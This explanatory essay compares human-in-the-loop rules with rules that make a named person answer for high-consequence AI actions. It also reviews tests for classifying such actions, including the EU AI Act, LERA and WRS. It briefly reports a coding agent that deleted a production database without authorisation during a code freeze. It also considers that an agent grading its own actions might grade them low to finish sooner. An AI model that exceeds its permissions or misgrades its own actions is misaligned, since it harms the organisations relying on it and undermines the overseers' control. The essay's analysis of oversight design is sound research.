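# Human responsibility for high-consequence AI actions, compared with human-in-the-loop rules

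## What human responsibility and human-in-the-loop rules each demand

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means keeping people able to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. Its familiar forms developed around systems with clear decision points, such as credit-scoring software whose results a bank officer reads before lending. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals by acting, whereas earlier software answered questions or asked permission at each step. An agent with the right permissions can send money, delete a database or change the settings on factory machinery, and some weapons pick their own targets once launched. Many of these actions are hard or impossible to undo.

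A rule for AI systems must specify what a person has to do before execution, the step at which a proposed action takes effect outside the system. The older approach requires a human in the loop, someone who takes part in each decision. Newer proposals would hold back a high-consequence action (one whose possible harm is severe, hard to reverse or widespread) until an identifiable human has taken responsibility for it. People easily confuse the two rules because one signature can satisfy both, but a human-in-the-loop rule is meant to catch machine errors, while a responsibility rule is meant to ensure that someone answers for any harm.

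*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports the views of people who govern AI agents inside companies. One practitioner insisted on "a human validation" before any agent changes machinery settings. According to the paper, regulators want to hold the deployer responsible, meaning the organisation that put the agent to work, but practitioners reply that a deployer can hardly watch every agent and every decision. A rule that refers to "the human" could therefore mean either the employee who validates an action or the organisation that deploys the agent.

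### The loop vocabulary

A human in the loop takes part in each decision or action, usually by approving it before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without direct human intervention. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises a usage in which a human in command determines how the system works at a high level. The European Commission, in its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, accepts in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command arrangements as ways to secure oversight. Some writers add a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), humans in the loop rubber-stamp decisions when volume is high, humans on the loop lose vigilance, and humans over the loop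 notice harm to individuals late.

A rule-writer most needs to know whether the action would go ahead if the person did nothing, and the loop metaphor hides this. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the terms by this test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. An older scale of automation puts a computer that acts once the human approves one step away from a computer that acts unless the human vetoes in time, although only the second would act if the operator fell asleep. Baum and Laux treat that step as a difference in kind.

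Corrective involvement also varies with timing, and the timing settles what a person can still do about any single action.

| Arrangement | Role, in Baum and Laux's terms | What the person can do about one particular action |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sign-off before each action | Constitutive | Withhold consent, and nothing happens |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | Corrective, synchronous | Stop it, if there is time |
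| Review of logs every day or week | Corrective, asynchronous | Nothing; the review can only change later behaviour |
| Authorised limits, set beforehand and open to revision | Corrective, anticipatory | Nothing at the time; the limits may already rule it out |

In a periodic review, a reviewer can stop an output only if the review comes before the output takes effect. For example, a reviewer who checks payments in the early evening can stop those held in a batch until later that evening, but not those sent at noon.

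A person can have several roles in controlling one machine. In Baum and Laux's example of an autonomous car, the driver must confirm each lane change and may override the route, but can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand, because the braking happens too fast. A rule that requires only "a human in the loop" does not specify which of these decisions it covers.

Even these definitions don't settle how to classify one very common arrangement, a screen that shows a single proposed action with yes and no buttons. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine. Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by what the person can contribute. If the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it, they call it trivial monitoring, as when a route planner offers the driver one route to accept or reject. If the planner offers several routes and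 the driver picks one, the human performs an endpoint action. If the driver and planner work out the trip back and forth, they call the interaction involved. The yes-or-no screen therefore puts a human in the loop on Baum and Laux's account but is only trivial monitoring on Chiodo and colleagues'. A drafter who wants the person to shape the action as well as permit it has to say so in the rule.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involving the human more, through repeated exchanges with the machine, makes the process easier to explain but responsibility harder to attribute, because it is difficult to tell which contribution decided the outcome. A single approval at the end is easy to trace to one person, but that person may have understood very little.

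### Five separate demands

A rule about humans and AI actions can require any of the following, alone or together:

- a person present, who sees what the system does;
- a power to stop the system before or during the action;
- prior approval, meaning a person's consent to one specific action before it takes effect;
- a person who must answer for the action, whether or not that person approved it;
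- liability, the legal duty to bear the cost or penalty when harm has occurred.

Being present, stopping an action and approving it are things a person does around the time the action is carried out, whereas answering for the action and being liable for it are obligations to other people afterwards, even if a rule assigns those obligations in advance.

Writers often use "accountability", "liability" and "responsibility" interchangeably. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the intergovernmental organisation's AI principles, distinguishes them. Accountability is an expectation that guides conduct and lets people or organisations explain the reasons for what they did. After a bad outcome, it includes acting to get a better one next time. Liability refers to adverse legal consequences. Responsibility can also carry moral expectations, but the OECD uses it for a causal link between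 an actor and an outcome as well. Proposals that make a human "take responsibility" before execution mostly call for accountability in this sense, because the person has to answer for the action whether or not they caused it. Liability can be separate from both accountability and responsibility. For example, an insurer may pay every claim against a company without anyone there having explained what went wrong.

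To answer for an action, a person also needs someone to answer to. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls an agent accountable to a forum if the forum can ask it for information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. A name in a log file does not by itself meet any of these conditions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, write, "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it." They examined 63 public documents on AI agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed so that someone could interrupt, and 1 clearly showed a way to contest an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail and could not see undisclosed controls, so the counts describe what developers and researchers publish, which may differ from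 what they run.

### Approving and answering come apart

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case in which an agent reads repayment histories, drafts reminders and proposes new repayment terms. For accounts it rates as risky, it proposes collection or a freeze. A clerk reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. An audit of the log finds that, at the same repayment risk, the agent more often proposes adverse action for accounts it has inferred to belong to women, an inference nobody asked it to make.

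The bias shows only across many accounts, and the clerk who approved the proposals saw them one at a time. Approving a proposal also does not give the clerk authority over the policy behind it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on the use of agents in small and medium-sized companies, says that an agent may prepare the validation of an invoice, but the finance department owns the booking and the payment. It also warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. Under this division of roles, the clerk supplies prior approval, while the department, or a named person in it, answers for the action. The clerk may still have to explain how carefully they reviewed the proposals, which is a much smaller responsibility than answering for the action itself.

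An owner can be responsible for an action that no human approved. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, drafts routine replies and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Reading each one first would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Suppose it sends a journalist details of a collaborator's unpublished work without anyone's approval. In their view, she owes the collaborator reasons even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier, when she set the agent's rules, limits and conditions for escalation. They call this strict moral answerability. It does not make her liable in court. They recognise moral luck as an objection, and it has some force, because two owners who took equal care may have to answer for very different outcomes.

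Liability can also fall on a person who was present and had the power to stop a system but approved none of its actions. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. They write that liability fell on the employee and that the law did not hold the company accountable at all. They borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects a faulty system.

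### The responsibility gap

A rule that requires some person to answer for every action may be unjust, according to one long-standing objection. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the traditional condition that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can freely form a decision and have alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer uses the operating manual to transfer control, and responsibility with it, to the user. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns down the house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

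Machines that learn while they operate disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own parameters in use. Matthias defines a responsibility gap as a situation where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. The lift example fits many current agents only loosely, because their models stay fixed between updates. His other argument, that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast to follow, fits them better.

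One solution is to have an expert verify each output and take responsibility for it, which is roughly what a prior-approval rule requires. Matthias rejects this in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He writes that if every machine could have its own controlling expert, nobody would need the machine. This is a good argument against checking every output but a weaker one against checking a few, since an agent that handles thousands of routine payments may well be worth having even if a person must approve the ten largest.

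In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) accept that causes are now spread across many actors and that agents act faster than people can intercept them. But they point out that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. Finding these people does not show that any one of them had enough control to be held responsible, so the argument only partly closes the responsibility gap.

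Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, although a person can have one without the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that tort law and strict liability require only fairly simple causal control. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention as well. A legislature can therefore make someone pay for a harm that nobody deserves blame for, but this doesn't make it fair to blame that person.

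### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the wording is still disputed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define it in a way that would also apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on has a causal role but too little information and too few options to control anything. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

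The tracking condition requires a system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or machinery stand in between. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently had the reasons or the facts been different. One example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it was given but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

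Baum and colleagues base their case for limits set in advance on this condition. They add that a system can track one kind of reason and miss another. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to each reason to brake or yield and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Limits set in advance are meant to make the system follow such plans and values even in actions the owner will never see.

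The tracing condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one satisfies the condition, even though no one intends any misuse. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training.

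Neither condition requires human approval, so a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop, provided that its behaviour tracks the right reasons and can be traced to someone with the necessary understanding. The clerk with 300 proposals a day might well fail the tracing condition. An action under meaningful human control can still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, and is plainly culpable. Tracing adds to a rule about responsible persons a check, before execution, that the person named as responsible for the action understands the system and knows that others will hold them to account for what it does.

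## Deciding which AI actions are high-consequence

A rule that holds back AI actions until a person takes responsibility for them has to specify which actions it covers. If it covers too many, people have to approve so many trivial refunds that they stop reading the requests, but an agent can do great damage before anyone has taken responsibility for it if the rule covers too few. Existing tests classify actions by the area in which the system works, by their consequences, by irreversibility alone, or by several factors that an assessor grades separately. These tests disagree even about ordinary cases such as a large bank transfer.

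### Area of use

The European Union's AI Act classifies whole systems as high-risk, and a system can qualify in two ways. The first is under product safety law. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. The second is under the Act's *Annex III*, which lists eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and education, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The system must also serve one of the purposes specified for its area, so use in education alone is not enough.

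To apply the list, a developer finds the relevant area, checks whether the system's intended purpose is listed there, and then checks whether the exception in Article 6(3) applies. That exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The law firm Gowling WLG interprets the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that the exception is narrow and depends on the facts. The Annex III rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank.

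Developers can tell from the list in Annex III whether a system is high-risk before it goes on the market, and nobody has to estimate the harm from a particular action. But the list classifies systems, not individual actions. A credit-scoring system is high-risk whether the loan is €200 or €200,000, while an agent whose purpose is not on the list can empty a company's account without being classified as high-risk. A drafter who uses Annex III for a rule about actions has to add a test for the action itself.

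### Consequence of the action

LERA, the Linda Energy Reliability Architecture, is a proposal for deciding when an AI system may act. Its author, Linda Liu, previously spent more than a decade working on energy systems through the company Winston Battery. The LERA Institute's *FAQ* grades situations by what happens if the action goes ahead:

- L0, ordinary: outcomes are reversible, errors are limited or recoverable, and responsibility stays local or informal.
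- L1, assistive: the system influences operations, but the consequences remain bounded and correctable.
- L2, structured: actions may carry significant cost, disruption or institutional consequences, and a human must explicitly hold responsibility.
- L3, irreversible: the action is irreversible, or nobody can tolerate failure, or the consequences extend beyond local correction.

An assessor considers what would happen if the action turned out to be wrong and picks the level that fits. Actions that are reversible, lower-risk and within existing rules can go through a faster process.

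The levels are easy to understand but leave the hard decisions to the assessor. They include no amounts or time limits, and a "significant cost" for a bakery can be negligible for a bank. L2 also includes human responsibility in its definition, so using it to decide when a human must hold responsibility is circular. Only the words about cost, disruption and institutional consequences help to distinguish one action from another.

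L3 has a different fault, which is that the word "or" lets an irreversible action qualify even if it causes no serious harm. Read literally, L3 includes a routine email sent to the wrong colleague, because nobody can unsend it once the colleague has read it. A drafter could fix this by requiring the harm to be both serious and irreversible.

### Irreversibility alone

Liu's companion proposal, the World Reliability Ruleset (WRS), removes the grades. Liu's *Establishing Structural Execution Boundaries for Irreversible AI Actions* (2026) treats execution as either permitted or blocked, and a single violated constraint blocks it. The full rule text, Liu's *WRS——世界可靠性规则集* (2026), applies to actions whose failure could cause irreversible physical consequences, systemic or cascading collapse, or loss of life or life support. It also applies to authorised force with real-world effects.

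The rules fall into five domains: energy release, motion, infrastructure, human life and armed force. Each rule specifies an irreversible consequence and a threshold at which the action must stop. An assessor works out which domains an action touches, often more than one, and checks every rule in each, regardless of industry. Liu avoids a list of scenarios because people would treat anything missing from it as safe. This is a fair criticism of Annex III, which has no entry for many actions that agents can now perform.

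WRS also has a gap, because Liu leaves data processing out of its scope until it leads to a physical or systemic commitment. A payment that ruins a family may be as permanent as a broken machine, but it fits none of the five domains. By contrast, Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, counts legal, financial and reputational consequences as irreversible when nobody can undo them, and gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. "Irreversible" therefore needs a definition before it can serve as a test.

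### Several graded factors

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, rate a stage of a task on four factors to find where human judgment or outside information must enter. (This Liu is Haoran Liu, not the author of LERA.)

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output verifiability | Mostly judgment in context | Sampled or partial checks | A check on every output |
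| Chain length and irreversibility | Short task, easy recovery | Errors spread, but recovery works | Long chain or major irreversible action |
| Goal contestability | Settled objective | Some choices of interpretation | Real dispute about the goal |
| Accountability weight | Minor outside consequences | Outcomes that need review or audit within the organisation | High-consequence decision, or formal sign-off, with a designated authority |

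The ratings place a job in one or more of five tiers: tasks a machine can verify, tasks people can audit by sampling, long open-ended tasks, tasks that set goals, and tasks an accountable person must sign for. For a coding agent, Li and colleagues put compilation in the machine-verifiable tier and a long run of edits in the open-ended tier. If the law requires someone to sign off on the release, the sign-off tier applies too.

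The ratings for recovery and accountability matter most to a responsibility rule, but both need care. The recovery factor combines two properties, so a long series of sandbox edits rates high even though each edit is easy to undo. The high grade for accountability depends on the phrase "high-consequence decisions", which is what a drafter is trying to define. Li and colleagues acknowledge that all the grades are qualitative judgments. Even so, a drafter can learn more from separate ratings, such as low for recovery and high for accountability, than from a single level.

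### Six actions under the four tests

Small changes in the facts alter several of the results, so the comparison below assumes these cases:

- a €20 refund to a customer;
- a €2 million transfer to a new payee, which the bank cannot recall;
- deletion of a company's live customer database, with no working backup;
- a switching command on a heavily loaded regional grid;
- a public health service's refusal to fund an operation;
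- release of a lethal weapon by armed forces.

Liu works through a grid case and a weapon case, and the other entries apply the wording of each test to the assumed facts.

| Action | Annex III | LERA | WRS | *The Ineliminable Anchor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | Outside | L0 | Outside | Irreversibility low, accountability low |
| Large transfer | Outside | L3 | Outside, unless it sets off a systemic failure | Irreversibility high, accountability medium or high |
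| Database deletion | Outside, with a possible exception for critical digital infrastructure | L3 | Outside, unless an essential service fails with it | Irreversibility high, accountability medium or high |
| Grid switching | High-risk if the AI is a safety component | L3 if a failure could spread | Blocks it unless a cascade is ruled out | Irreversibility high, accountability medium or high |
| Refusal of treatment | High-risk | L2 if an appeal can succeed in time, otherwise L3 | Within scope if survival is at stake, but blocking may not help | Irreversibility high, accountability high |
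| Weapon release | Outside the Act | L3 | Blocks it | Irreversibility high, accountability high |

The four tests agree without qualification only on the refund. They differ most in practice on the transfer and the deletion, which LERA and the graded factors treat as serious but Annex III and WRS usually miss. Li and colleagues cite a real example of such a deletion, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database without authorisation during a code freeze. With a tested backup, the same deletion would drop to L2 under LERA and to medium on the recovery factor.

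Whether an AI agent on the electricity grid counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The European Commission explains that such components in the electricity supply are high-risk because their failure could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity. An agent that isolates a dangerous fault fits this description well. An agent that only shifts load to cut costs fits less clearly, even though it may open the same breaker. In Liu's example, the substation is working normally, but analysts cannot rule out an imbalance in the neighbouring region, and that uncertainty is enough to block the switch.

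Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care, and systems for emergency patient triage. A private clinic's agent that turns patients away might not be covered, though it could still be high-risk as a medical device. The weapon is outside Annex III because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the whole Act, regardless of how dangerous they are.

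Any test built around actions also has difficulty with the refusal of treatment. While blocking a transfer leaves the money where it was, blocking a refusal still leaves the patient without an operation, and the wait can be as harmful as the refusal. A rule for such cases has to specify what happens in the meantime, for example that treatment continues until a doctor decides.

### A small probability of irreversible harm

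The main argument for WRS is that a low probability should not justify an action that might do irreversible harm. Liu writes that a small probability multiplied by an irreversible outcome yields a permanent change of state, not a small risk. Taken literally, this is wrong, because it yields a small chance of a permanent change. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between a one-in-two and a one-in-a-billion chance of death, though death is equally permanent in both cases.

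Liu makes a better argument in the same passage, based on repetition. If each action has an independent probability *p* of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one harm in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and an agent acts 1,000 times a day, the chance of harm is about 31% over one year and 97% over ten. A regulator who approved the agent based on the risk of a single action would therefore have accepted near-certain harm over ten years.

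This shows that a limit on each action is not enough, but not that the limit must be zero, because a regulator can also limit the total. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes the risk to the public from a plant as likelihood times consequences, and its health objectives cover both early deaths and deaths from cancer. EPRI, an industry research institute, gives a related objective of 1 in 100,000 per year for the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. That objective is above zero even though the harm would be irreversible.

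The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) distinguishes deterministic rules, which assess safety without considering how likely an event is, from risk-informed rules, which consider both probability and consequence. WRS is deterministic in this sense.

The nuclear comparison is limited because engineers can study a reactor design for decades, whereas a company may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. Testing alone offers little help with such rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 actions, a tester would need about 300,000 representative trials without a failure, and might have to start again after an update. WRS's argument is strong where nobody has a credible estimate. A drafter can refuse to accept an agent's own confidence as proof of safety without rejecting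 all use of probability.

### The objection from ordinary action

A ban on actions with any chance of causing irreversible harm would stop far more than dangerous actions, because almost every physical movement carries some risk of it. One of Liu's motion rules applies when nobody can physically undo a movement, or when inertia could still cause harm after a stop command. The operator may not use emergency braking as a reason to proceed. Another rule applies when the system cannot confirm where other people or vehicles are going. Read strictly, these rules would prevent anyone from driving a delivery van, because the driver can never be certain that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement.

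The weapon rules are just as strict. A strike must not go ahead if there is any chance of affecting a non-target, and a separate rule blocks any action that is certain to kill. A confirmed target can proceed to evaluation under one rule and still have the strike blocked by the other. WRS therefore amounts to a ban on using lethal weapons, unless a person insists on going ahead and takes the action outside the ruleset.

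Defenders of WRS could reply that its thresholds will be precise in practice, but setting a precise threshold still requires a judgment about probability. Liu gives the example of a battery system that must stop when temperature differences between cells exceed safety parameters. That rule is workable, but engineers choose such parameters because failure below them is rare enough to accept. They judge the probability when they set the threshold, instead of leaving it to an operator at the moment of action. This may well be an improvement, since engineers have more time and face less pressure than an operator in an emergency.

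Blocking an action can also cause irreversible harm. If an operator is not allowed to open a breaker until a cascade is impossible, an overloaded line may fail and start the cascade. Liu accepts that a system may stay blocked permanently and describes this as a choice to put avoiding irreversible harm above continuity. That priority does not determine whether to block an action when inaction could also cause irreversible harm. Liu accounts for this in one part of the health-care rules, which keeps life support running in a conservative mode while blocking further medical actions that rely on bad data.

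### The value of waiting

Economics offers a way to give irreversibility extra weight without making it decisive. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, it is valuable to keep the option of choosing differently after learning more. Li summarises this "quasi-option value" and applies it to digital actions.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old database, which would save €10,000. There is a 5% chance that the company will need the data later, in which case losing them would cost €150,000. Deletion today has an expected value of €10,000 − 0.05 × €150,000 = €2,500, so it looks worthwhile if we consider only today's choice.

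Now suppose that an audit next week will show whether the company needs the data. If the company waits, it will delete the database in the 95% of cases where the audit finds no need for it, and keep it in the rest. Before any cost of delay, that plan is worth 0.95 × €10,000 = €9,500. Waiting without an audit would leave the company with the same choice as today, worth €2,500. The quasi-option value of keeping the database is the difference, €7,000. In general, if *V* is the net benefit of the irreversible action and E is the average over what may turn out to be true,

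quasi-option value = E[max(*V*, 0)] − max(E[*V*], 0).

The company should wait a week before deleting the database unless the delay costs more than €7,000. With a reliable backup, it could delete the database today and restore it after the audit, so it would have no reason to wait. Irreversibility matters here because it prevents people from using what they learn later.

Li draws a stronger conclusion, that optimisation is the wrong approach when the harm from an error is unbounded and irreversible. The example shows only that the first calculation goes wrong because it leaves out the later choice. An expected-value calculation that includes that choice gets the right answer. The method needs usable probabilities and comparable losses, which is a serious restriction when lives are at stake. A legislature may still prohibit some actions absolutely, for instance because it thinks no benefit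 can justify a killing, but quasi-option value is not a reason for an absolute prohibition.

The same reasoning applies to human approval. A pause has quasi-option value only if someone may learn something during it that could change the decision. A clerk with 96 seconds for each proposal may delay an action without learning anything new. When a grid fault is growing by the second, the delay may do more harm than even a useful check would prevent, and limits set in advance will usually work better.

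### Small actions that add up

All of these tests work best on one large, visible action. A €20 refund is L0, and the FAQ has no rule for treating 10,000 of them differently. Money is the simplest case because a rule can cap the running total. Other harms are harder to count, such as the bias in debt collection that an audit found only by comparing many accounts. Annex III is better suited to these cumulative harms than the tests for single actions, because it classifies the system and so covers every decision the system makes, however small.

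Li and colleagues give a formula for errors that build up during a long task. Let *p* be the lowest probability that a step is correct, given that all earlier steps were, and let τ be the reliability that the designer demands between two checks. The greatest number of steps between checks is

*L*\* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, their illustration, the answer is 13 steps. A designer who demanded 99% reliability from the same agent would get zero, because even a single step falls short. If each step were 99.9% reliable, the answer would be 10. Li and colleagues also place a check before serious irreversible actions, wherever these fall in the sequence. The formula counts mistakes, however, so it cannot detect a thousand purchases that each comply with the rules but together exhaust a budget.

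### One action in several parts

An agent, or a person using one, can also divide a high-consequence action into steps that look harmless. For example, one agent pauses a database's backups, another shortens how long old copies are kept, and a third clears the live tables. Either of the first two steps is reversible on its own, and an assessor who saw only the third might assume the backups still worked.

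Under the EU's draft guidelines, as Gowling WLG summarises them, splitting a system into modules does not avoid high-risk classification, and a group of cooperating agents needs an end-to-end assessment. A rule about actions could apply the same principle by classifying the combined effect of all steps that serve one purpose or affect one target. WRS checks one action against several domains, so that a missile launch counts as force, energy release and motion at once, but it does not specify when several actions count as one.

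### Harm that appears late

Whether people can reverse an action often depends on when they notice the mistake. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can undo a wrong deletion on day 29 but not on day 31. An appeal can correct a refusal of treatment this week but perhaps not after the disease has spread. An assessor should therefore compare the time available for recovery with how long people will probably take to discover the error. If discovery usually takes longer, the action is irreversible in practice, even if the technical manual describes it as reversible.

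The four levels in LERA do not mention delay. Another page about the proposal, Winston Battery's *How does LERA preserve human judgment and final responsibility?*, extends the requirement for human authorisation to consequences that are "irreversible, delayed, or socially unacceptable". Including delayed consequences is sensible but very broad, since most decisions have some. Comparing the two periods would narrow the requirement to cases where delay removes the chance of repair.

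### Who does the classifying

Under the AI Act, several bodies help decide which systems are high-risk. The legislature wrote Annex III, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the consolidated text, notes that the European Commission can amend it. Developers first classify their own systems and must document their reasons if they rely on the exception. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help them, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer can therefore misclassify its system even when acting in good faith.

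LERA has no comparable institutions. *LERA* (Liu, 2026) leaves who makes the judgment to "governance choice", and the LERA Institute's *Standards Roadmap* postpones detailed review frameworks until public discussion has matured. In the meantime, a company that adopted the levels would grade its own actions. Because high grades could delay its work, it would have a reason to grade low.

The agent itself is a worse choice for grading its actions. Its grade may rely on a backup that does not exist, and if a low grade lets it finish its task sooner, training may favour low grades. Under Liu's useful rule for missing information, the system must treat the threshold as crossed if nobody can confirm that the data behind a check are genuine, current and complete. A drafter could combine this rule with a list of actions and limits that someone outside the project sets beforehand. The agent could then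 raise an action's grade when it detected something unusual, but only a named person could lower one, with a recorded reason.

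## What general AI oversight laws require of the human

General laws on AI mostly require that a person be able to supervise a system and step in when it goes wrong. They seldom require anyone to approve an action before the system takes it, and none of the main EU, British, South Korean and Vietnamese statutes makes a named individual answer for each action. The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules and divides oversight between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Data protection law instead gives people rights against decisions that a machine makes alone.

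### What the provider must build in

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as those on the Annex III list. Its first paragraph requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider's duty is to make oversight possible, so a provider that builds a good control panel may have complied even if nobody looks at it, although the deployer has not. A panel that shows 500 alarms a minute would not meet the requirement, because nobody could use it to oversee the system effectively.

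Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore a backstop for a system that should already be fairly safe. Paragraph 2 does not cover a company's financial losses, so Article 14 is a poor model for a rule about payments.

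Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants could build a screen that explains each score and instruct employers to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications.

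Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
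- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Some of these abilities offer less protection than they seem to. Training can make people aware of automation bias without making them less prone to it. The ability to reverse an output is of no use when the action cannot be undone, as with an irrecoverable transfer.

To ensure that the system halts "in a safe state", the provider must do more than add a stop button. Suppose an agent is moving patient records between two databases, and an operator stops it after it has deleted the originals but before it has written the copies. The agent has halted, but the records are lost. To comply, the provider would have to design the agent to copy and check each record before deleting anything.

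### Stopping an action and approving it

Under these four paragraphs, a system can act without a person approving each action, provided that someone can understand, override and stop it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the overseer's role is corrective, so an action goes ahead unless the overseer intervenes.

In some cases, however, a stop button is not enough for a provider to comply. For example, a gas network's safety system might control a valve that does serious damage within two seconds if opened wrongly, while an alert operator needs ten seconds to notice and react. Since oversight has to be effective and match the risk, the provider would need to keep the valve closed until someone confirms the opening, or set limits beforehand that rule out a wrong one. Article 14 leaves this choice to the provider. A drafter who wants prior approval for a particular kind of action has to write that requirement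 separately.

In *The Interposition Problem*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Valente (2026) argues that Article 14 was designed for systems that give recommendations, which a human reviews before acting. With an agent, the human reviews the action afterwards, if at all. Valente is partly right, because an agent's output often takes effect before anyone can disregard it. But the paragraph on automation bias mentions systems that give recommendations "in particular", which implies that the article covers other systems too, and a stop button makes sense only for something that is already running.

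Valente proposes a list of actions that no agent may carry out autonomously, whatever the user has agreed to. It includes binding contracts, irreversible medical decisions and irrevocable payments above a threshold. The list would require the prior approval that Article 14 mostly leaves out, and it is short enough that people would not get too many requests. The payment rule is flawed, though, because the user sets the threshold. A user could set it at €10 million and so consent in advance to nearly everything the rule is supposed to prohibit.

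The same proposal would have assessors examine approval screens before a system goes on the market. Very fast approvals, or nearly identical approval rates for trivial and serious actions, would suggest that users were approving actions without really considering them. Article 14 has no such test, although a provider could hardly call oversight effective if its own trials showed this pattern.

### Two people for a biometric match

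Paragraph 5 is the exception because it requires human confirmation before the deployer acts on the system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

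Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system to find people whom a court has banned from attending, and the system matches a visitor to someone on the list. The guard is not allowed to turn the visitor away unless the two reviewers confirm the match, so they act as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The paragraph requires them to confirm the identification, but not to approve what the guard does next. The guard could therefore use far too much force on a visitor they had identified correctly.

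The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer catches fewer errors if both reviewers tend to make the same ones. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 1% of them. If the second reviewer copies the first, the figure stays at 10%. It also stays at 10% if both make their mistakes on the same blurred photographs, even if neither knows what the other decided. A deployer could make shared mistakes less likely by giving the reviewers different evidence, such as a second photograph or an identity document.

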